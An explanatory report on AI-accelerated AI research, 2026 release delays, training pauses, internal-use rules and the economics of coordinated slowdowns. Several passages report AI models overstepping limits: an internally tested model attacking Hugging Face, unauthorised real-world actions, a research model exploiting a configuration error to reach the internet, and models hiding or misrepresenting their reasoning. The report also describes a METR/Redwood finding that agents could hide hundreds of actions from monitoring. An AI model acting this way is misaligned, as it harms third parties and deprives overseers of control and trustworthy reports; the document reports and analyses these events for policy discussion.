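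The following month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have meant only that AI helps researchers to design, train and debug models. Both statements could then be true, if AI's help has only made up for new ideas getting harder to find. Progress may also have sped up after the October report. A measured index is better evidence than a remark in an interview, so DeepMind's case still counts against a large effect, at least up to the autumn.

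The strongest evidence for a large effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The main result, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), is that the yearly gain rose around October 2025 from about 15 points to about 29, or 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

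METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Its staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI adds about 11 of the 29 points a year, and none of those 11 depends on releasing a new model.

These estimates are shaky. Other ways of analysing the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and Lorica notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the tests use tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to automate. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI.

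Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would take much more than twice the research work. A model's capability depends on both training compute and methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if compute grows as before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the chips stay the same, progress in methods rises only with the square root of the work, so researchers would need to do four to nine times as much (2² to 3²). Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report gains of about 12 times from their internal models. By the same reasoning, the fourfold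 gain in the March poll would only double the speed at which methods improve, and overall progress would speed up by less.

The most alarming forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. By their definition, a company would rather have this AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. Three months earlier, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

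Lifland and colleagues take their speed-up figure of 1.7 from METR's estimates, so it is not a second measurement. They call METR's work the biggest reason for their new dates. Their previous forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026, and they have not determined why their model missed it. Their simple methods now give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, while the full model, restricted to runs that match METR's figures, gives February 2027.

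This evidence makes a real speed-up at Anthropic likely, but its size is very uncertain, and DeepMind's figures suggest that it may not be general. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which overall progress has doubled from its fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. The company told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

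Even if AI speeds up research only modestly, the effect matters for a deployment slowdown because it can compound as each model helps build the next. A release delay gives schools and regulators a fixed number of months to prepare, while the developer's staff may need fewer months to build each new model. To slow the arrival of more capable systems, a group would have to limit training, internal use, or both.

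### Harm before release

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune (2026) reports that models under internal testing at Anthropic had also taken unauthorised actions in the real world. Delaying the release of OpenAI's models could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened before they were released.

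Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt that their companies can ever release their strongest models safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on November 24, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

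Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would be the longest possible release delay, but the companies' staff would still be working with systems that many of them believe are unsafe.

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded more directly to the idea of internal-only models, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility begins in training and covers how it uses its own models, and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts its own interests.

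The sources are anonymous, and people worried enough to talk to a journalist may not be typical of their colleagues. But Anthropic, in its reply, accepts the main point that a model can be dangerous even without customers. Releasing a model to customers adds other risks, such as criminal misuse, which a delay still reduces.

Outsiders have begun to examine internal use, with the companies' permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside a company might act against the company's wishes.

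### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a limit on how the company uses its new models internally. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security work, as Parekh (2026) explains in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. They can also continue capability research with older models.

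The wait is meant to keep each model from immediately starting work on the next. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, that an agency could extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference in length to pressure from investors and competitors.

Olle Häggström, the Swedish mathematician who attacked Bostrom's paper, finds the offer absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's control. A 14-day wait for each generation would delay this by 84 days in total. He thinks control may well be lost in fewer generations, which would make the delay even shorter. In his view, a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance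 to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do, and preferably abandon the project.

The delay would reach even 84 days only if capability research stopped completely during each wait, as Häggström acknowledges. In practice researchers would keep working with the previous model. If each new model lets them work 20% faster than the last, they do in 14 days with the old model what would take about 11.7 days with the new one. Each wait then delays them by only 2.3 days, or about two weeks over six generations.

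The AI Futures Project's more detailed model produces a similar result. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much later two milestones would arrive if Anthropic's wait, or the longer one Amodei proposes requiring by law, applied throughout the period of rapid AI progress.

| Length of wait | Six generations, if capability research stopped | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) |
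|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | 360–540 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. He generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If it covered only major new models, a developer could use a series of slightly better ones without waiting. Staff would also have to decide what counts as capability research, which is difficult when better debugging tools help both safety and training teams.

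Anthropic does not present the 14-day wait as sufficient. Amodei calls it an "experiment" and a "first small step" towards a speed limit, and says the company may lengthen it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as steps that the company hopes to formalise over time. Calling the wait an experiment is a fair answer to the charge that 84 days will not save anyone, because a trial could show whether staff can follow such a rule and what they lose by following it. Lifland, who wants a much longer wait, also sees value in the practice. Häggström's moral objection remains unanswered. An experiment also needs some test of success, and a wait that stays at 14 days while models improve ever faster would achieve very little.

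Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, had earlier suggested almost the reverse of a release delay. Willison (2026) quotes his proposal from June that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. This would avoid concentrating power in the leading company. Howard thought it would also stop the frontier from advancing, but a rival could presumably use the model to build a better one. That rival would then have to stop using its own model for research, and a third company could overtake it. Howard was arguing that a leading company that wants to slow self-improvement should start by restricting itself, though he does not want to slow it at all.

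### Do existing laws cover internal use?

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The framework must provide for a review of those assessments before a developer decides to use a model extensively in-house. Developers must also send summaries of the assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. California can fine a developer that breaks these rules, but SB 53 does not require a waiting period or give the state a general power to block internal use.

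New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers internal use. Amendments made it similar to California's law, and both rely mainly on developers' own frameworks and reports to the state. Neither law would stop a developer's staff from using a new model for research on the day its training ended.

A research model that never leaves the company could fall largely outside the European Union's AI Act. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models depend mainly on placing a model on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble also excludes a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

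The Act's voluntary code of practice partly fills this gap. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assess and reduce the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. This commitment can cover months of internal use before a release in Europe, but it gives regulators much less power over a model that the developer never intends to sell there. Amodei's proposed American law would require a risk assessment whenever internal use of a new frontier model begins, and would let the government block that use if the danger was unacceptable.

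## What happened when releases were delayed?

In 2026, developers and the US government held back several frontier models, and two developers interrupted training. Each delay covered one company and lasted days or weeks. Even so, these delays are the best evidence on who can delay a release and what the developer and its rivals do in the meantime.

| Delay in 2026 | Who decided | What it stopped | Length | What carried on |
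|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Anthropic | Access for all but about 50 organisations, later about 200 | Nine weeks, until a public version of its successor | Internal use; work on the successor |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | US Commerce Department | Access for foreign nationals and, in practice, everyone | 19 days | Training; sales of older Claude models |
| GPT-5.6 (June) | OpenAI, at the government's request | Access for all but about 20 companies at first | 13 days | Training; sales of older models |
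| OpenAI's newest models (summer) | OpenAI | Some training and internal use | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs; sales |
| OpenAI's newest models (September) | OpenAI | Training and internal use | 6 or 11 days | Security testing; sales |
| Anthropic's next model (disclosed in November) | Anthropic | The start of its training | At least six weeks | Other research; sales |

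### Two earlier delays

In 2019, OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to delay a release. In February it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, two recent computer science graduates had built and published a copy of about the same size. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. Its research continued, and GPT-3 followed in 2020.

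According to Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called that caution a "misplaced worry" in April 2026 and said the company would rather deploy its systems and learn from what happened. His position is close to Gans's argument for learning by adopting, but within four months he was slowing a release again.

Italy's data protection authority imposed a delay at the end of March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy while keeping it available elsewhere. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered.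 They also found that more Italians began using tools that get around national blocks.

### Anthropic keeps Mythos to a few

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. One flaw it found had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first users were 11 large outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use so they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

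Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2, and that the company invited about 150 more organisations. The figure comes from the company that made the model, and finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. But the partners had early access and a specific task.

The public got a version on June 9, according to mythos.one, a personal site about the model. Anthropic released the successor in two forms. The restricted Mythos 5 kept its full cybersecurity abilities. The public Fable 5 ran on the same model but sent risky questions, such as those on hacking or biology, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. So most customers waited nine weeks for the model's general abilities and did not get the most dangerous ones. In October Anthropic set up three tiers of access for security professionals, which suggests that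 the delay is becoming a lasting difference in access between users.

Rivals kept working during the delay. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, and by late June it described its next model as competitive with Mythos on an important cybersecurity test. The partners therefore had about 11 weeks before another company announced something similar. Anthropic also continued its research and had a successor ready to release two months after the April announcement.

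### Washington withdraws two models

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and did so that night.

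Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to trick Fable 5 into bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the trick unlocked the model's hacking abilities in only one narrow case and would probably work on other public models, including GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale. It said that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the warning apparently came from Amazon, and calls the decision arbitrary because officials had no agreed threshold for danger and ran no formal test. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of its models, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the decision was a safety measure or a punishment.

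Commerce did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. This law lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce often sends such letters about chip sales to specific Chinese customers, but it had never used one so broadly. A Harvard Law Review essay argues that export rules fit the case poorly, partly because the department has said that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The Trump administration had also rescinded the rule that would have created an export category for model weights.

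Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, without a court having to settle the matter. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that a technology reaches people who should not have it. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

The order probably did little to slow AI development, although Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who called it "cartoonish", speculated that people who fear AI might welcome it for doing so. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of two products, but its older models stayed available and nobody ordered it to stop training. The order did restrict internal use by barring non-citizen staff from the company's best models. It seems to have done so only because US law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the US as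 an export.

### GPT-5.6 in stages

On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, with Sol the most powerful. Altman had planned to release them to everyone that day. At the Trump administration's request, he began with around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent the government names and officials responded.

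OpenAI's own rules did not require it to hold Sol back. In tests against the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but could not complete one, so it stayed below the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI still planned two more weeks of security testing by people before the full launch, so the delay had at least one practical use. The company agreed to the limited start as the quickest way to a wide release, but said in its announcement that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

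The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI scheduled it for the next day (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). Anthropic had its models back by July 1, so for about a week customers everywhere could buy Anthropic's best public model, while most could not buy OpenAI's. The delay did not stop OpenAI's research. That summer, an unreleased prototype more capable than Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had never intended to release the prototype.

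### A voluntary framework in secret

Ten days before the Commerce letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order instructs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. A developer may then ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to qualify for review. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the wider release. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed in May to provide early access, but those agreements did not allow officials to block releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

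Section 3(c) states that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads this as ruling out an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, but points out that a benchmark for dangerous abilities is what a mandatory system would need. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licences through this order anyway, because it invoked no existing statute that would allow them and Congress had passed no new one.

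The White House says it finished the framework on August 1, but it did not publish it. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes a lawsuit that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a month later to learn what the framework contains, which companies take part and what law supports it. Even the text may not settle much, since Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it does not define what counts as a sufficient national risk. In a September 9 letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups, including free-market and progressive ones, accepted that parts might have to stay secret but asked for the standards and procedures. They objected, among other things, that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers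 at a disadvantage.

Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, or whether a participating developer could share a model with foreign governments. This matters for any international delay because Britain, for example, could not plan its own tests around an American review without knowing whether it would be allowed to see the model.

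*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner says the administration now acts as a licensing authority for frontier models, deciding what standards they must meet, who may have them early and when everyone else may buy them. The Commerce Department had just shut down Anthropic's best products when officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so refusing would have been risky. Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but he objects to a president doing so secretly, without an appeal, when he could favour a company in which his family had invested.

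There is good evidence that OpenAI acted under pressure, since it said publicly that it wanted a wider launch. The evidence that the framework itself works as a licence is weaker. Commerce acted against Anthropic over a jailbreak, not for refusing a review, and both restrictions came before the framework was complete. Nobody outside the government and the companies knows whether a developer has since refused a review, or what happened if one did. Under a real licensing system, applicants would at least know what they had to do, and Anthropic wants a statutory process that could block unsafe releases under clear and transparent rules.

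### Europe's timetable and China's approvals

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its rules applied in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, took effect in February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those developers in August 2026. The strictest rules for the use of AI in fields like hiring, credit and education were due the same month.

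The EU then postponed those strict rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. The technical standards that companies would need to comply were late, and many national authorities were not ready. The postponement let companies keep selling high-risk systems without the new checks for longer. A regulator that wants to slow adoption until standards exist would instead have to keep products off the market until the standards are ready.

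China comes closer to a rule that delays public access without restricting research. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public. In practice, registration works as approval. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train any model and use it internally.

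The search company Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not release it to the public until the end of August. Approvals then became routine, and the authorities had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Under their technical guidance, a company should prepare at least 2,000 test questions, sample 1,000 of them and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. Much of the test concerns political content, discrimination and privacy, so a model could pass it easily and still be very good at hacking.

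China's system shows that a state can require permission for hundreds of public AI services without stopping the research behind them. It provides much less evidence about delaying the release of dangerous frontier models, which was never its main purpose. It also does little to slow the spread of Chinese open-weight models abroad.

### When companies stopped training

OpenAI has interrupted training at least twice since July, while customers kept using its released models. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18,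 when the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller runs continued, and safety work got first access to the newly secured systems. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

OpenAI was also slowing the release of its next model, Astra, which showed early signs of reaching the "critical" threshold that Sol had not reached. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's lead and said in mid-August that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public.

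The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again. Training resumed on October 1. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says the pause lasted 11 days, but Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to September 25, which would make it six. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company also restarted internal use of its most advanced models, so the pause had covered more than training. OpenAI still held its annual developer conference on September 29, during the pause.

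OpenAI used the delay to test whether teams of AI agents could break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a separate review earlier in the year, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs. Outsiders also have only OpenAI's own account of what it stopped and when.

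Anthropic's delay was longer, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. On November 30 he disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main reasons were to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said the company would wait longer if necessary, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

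At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year on its capability index, a six-week delay would be a real setback of about 3 points if it slowed everything by the same amount. But only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started, and companies often start big projects late for ordinary reasons. The disclosure is more believable because Amodei made it less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when he had reason not to tell investors that a product would be late.

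### How far one government's power reaches

The United States can cut off worldwide access to an American closed model in an evening. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and no other government had a say in whether they kept it. AI Futures Project forecasters think the US government could also already require American companies to slow frontier development, with little setup time. The June events support their view that the government can control releases. There is less evidence that it could slow training, since OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own pauses and officials have not yet had to check that a company kept one.

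The US government also has to want a delay. Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in the week of OpenAI's September pause and agreed to share information about AI dangers. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

The withdrawal worked because Fable 5 was a closed model from a company subject to American law. The Commerce Department could not have done the same to an open-weight model, or to one that a Chinese company hosts in China. Customers also still had a frontier model to use during each of these delays. They could use GPT-5.5 when Fable 5 was withdrawn, and they soon had Fable 5 again when OpenAI held back GPT-5.6. A worldwide delay would remove that alternative, so there would presumably be much more demand for exceptions, smuggled access and open-weight models, which trail the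 best closed ones by some months.

These delays were also too short to test what happens when unreleased progress builds up. At the usual 14 points a year, 19 days without new models leaves the public less than one point behind, and even Anthropic's nine-week delay with Mythos left it only about two and a half points behind. A six-month delay would be nearly ten times as long as the only worldwide delay a government has ordered, and every developer would have to observe it at the same time.

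## Why does no firm slow down alone, and what could firms agree on?

An AI company that delays a model by itself loses customers to its rivals, and the public soon gets a similar model from one of them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in June that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the public deliberation that is missing. Anthropic added that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Every leading developer could sincerely make the same offer without any of them slowing down.

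### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives made-up payoffs, with firm A's first. Higher numbers are better.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 for slowing down and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for slowing down and 1 for racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down together. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the leading AI companies.

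A promise alone changes nothing, because each firm still gains by breaking it. Suppose the firms accept inspections that catch a lone racer half the time, and a penalty of 4 if it is caught. Racing alone is then worth 2 on average (4 − ½ × 4), which is less than the 3 from slowing down together, so neither firm gains by breaking the agreement as long as the other keeps it. Any expected penalty above 1 would be enough, but even perfect inspections would not work without a penalty.

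Mutual racing remains stable too. A firm whose rival races still gets 1 for racing and 0 for slowing down, so it won't slow down unless it expects its rival to do the same. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so slowing down is better only if p is above one half. That condition is harder to meet with more firms. If six firms join and one racing is enough to make the rest race, each depends on all five others slowing down. Even if each of the five is independently 85% likely to slow down, the chance that all of them do is only 44%.

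A law can do more than an agreement, because it can penalise every firm that races, including one whose rival raced first. With an expected penalty of 2 for racing, a firm that raced alone would get a payoff of 2, and if both raced, each would get −1. Slowing down would then be the better choice whatever the other firm did, so neither firm would need to trust the other.

Real firms also play more than once, since they release models every few months and can respond to a rival's breach by racing themselves. If one breach would end all future restraint, a firm chooses between a payoff of 3 in every round and a payoff of 4 once, followed by 1 in every later round. Restraint is then the better choice for any firm that values each round at least a third as much as the one before, even without a regulator. But this works only if firms notice breaches and there is always a next round. A company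 that expects recursive self-improvement may think that one secret lead could decide the whole race.

Firms might also do better from slowing down alone than the game's payoff of 0 suggests. OpenAI unilaterally stopped training in September, and Anthropic postponed its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI says in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that its pause came "at a real competitive cost". Evidently a company will accept a competitive disadvantage for a few weeks when it fears what its own model might do, but it has much less reason to accept one for six months so that schools and regulators can prepare.

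Firms could agree to delay releases, to limit their use of unreleased models for research, or both, so treating slowing down as a single action is another simplification. If a firm broke an agreement to delay a release, rivals would notice the same day because product launches are public. They might never learn that a competitor had used an unreleased model for research.

Finally, the game leaves out everyone except the two firms. The same payoffs could describe two companies that agree to keep prices high, each earning its payoff of 3 at its customers' expense. Competition law exists to stop that kind of cooperation, and it makes no automatic exception for companies that say they are cooperating for safety.

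### Why a late release hurts sooner than late research

The leading developers need fast-growing sales to justify what they and their suppliers have spent. Axios calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and links roughly 40% of the stock market to AI.

Even the leading company is under pressure not to slow down. In September, Dave Karpf, a media scholar at George Washington University, described Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) as the current winner of the AI race. Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. A long release delay could have ended those profits just as investors were deciding what the company was worth.

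By the time a model is ready for release, its developer has already paid to train it. Each month of delay costs the developer the revenue the model would have earned and lets rivals sign up customers who may not come back. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month until a rival matched it six months later. If the developer delays release by six months and the rival does not wait, the developer could lose the whole $6 billion.

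Postponing research also costs a developer money, possibly more in the end than delaying a release, but the loss comes later and is harder to see. The developer keeps selling its current models and can use some of the chips from the postponed training run to serve customers. Delaying a release, by contrast, frees chips for research, which earns nothing that quarter. Investors will see a missed launch in the next accounts but may never hear about a postponed experiment.

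Investors expect a lot from AI firms. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). OpenAI chose to delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also want a return.

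These incentives probably help explain why the companies' proposals mostly concern training and internal use. Almost none call for a general delay in releasing finished products.

### What firms have proposed or signed

| Proposal (2026) | What it would limit | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" staff statement, July | The pace of AI development; no specific rule for internal use or release | Nobody |
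| Amodei's three steps, September | The rate of capability gains, and so mainly training and research; evaluators would check practices but limit nothing themselves | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September | No stage; it sets out controls and audits for training and deployment | Six companies, with no legal penalty |
| Amodei's five legislative principles, November | Research use of new models, unsafe internal use or release, and the overall pace | Nobody unless legislators adopt them; Anthropic follows some voluntarily |
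| OpenAI's shared limits, November | The training of models beyond an agreed capability | Nobody |

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed "Pacing the Frontier". They urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. According to Axios, OpenAI's management helped shape the wording.

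Staff support may still change a company's incentives. Amodei says that when people choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". If he is right, caution helps a company recruit, a benefit that the two-firm game leaves out. But this is his own account of Anthropic's recruits, and a better reputation among engineers may not make up for months of lost sales.

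The first of Amodei's three steps is to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI has made the same commitment as Anthropic. Evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has announced a pilot with OpenAI towards embedded evaluations, in a notice above its *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026).

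An embedded evaluator could see what customers cannot, such as what staff do with a new model before its release. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because serious government penalties back them up. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he says that Amodei's proposals have the vague shape of a good idea but "fall apart in the details". In terms of the game, evaluators raise the chance of detecting a breach, but the penalty stays close to zero apart from bad publicity. They could still be useful as inspectors under a later law.

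Amodei's second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". He accepts that some of this is legally difficult and will need government support. The third step extends coordination to authoritarian governments, where verification is harder. The steps need not happen in order, but Anthropic can take only the first alone.

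In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast developers could use AI to build its successors and, more broadly, control the pace of frontier AI development. The limit on using AI to build its successors is the legal version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. Assessments and tests could delay a dangerous model's release, but developers could start selling a model that passed as soon as they liked. Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

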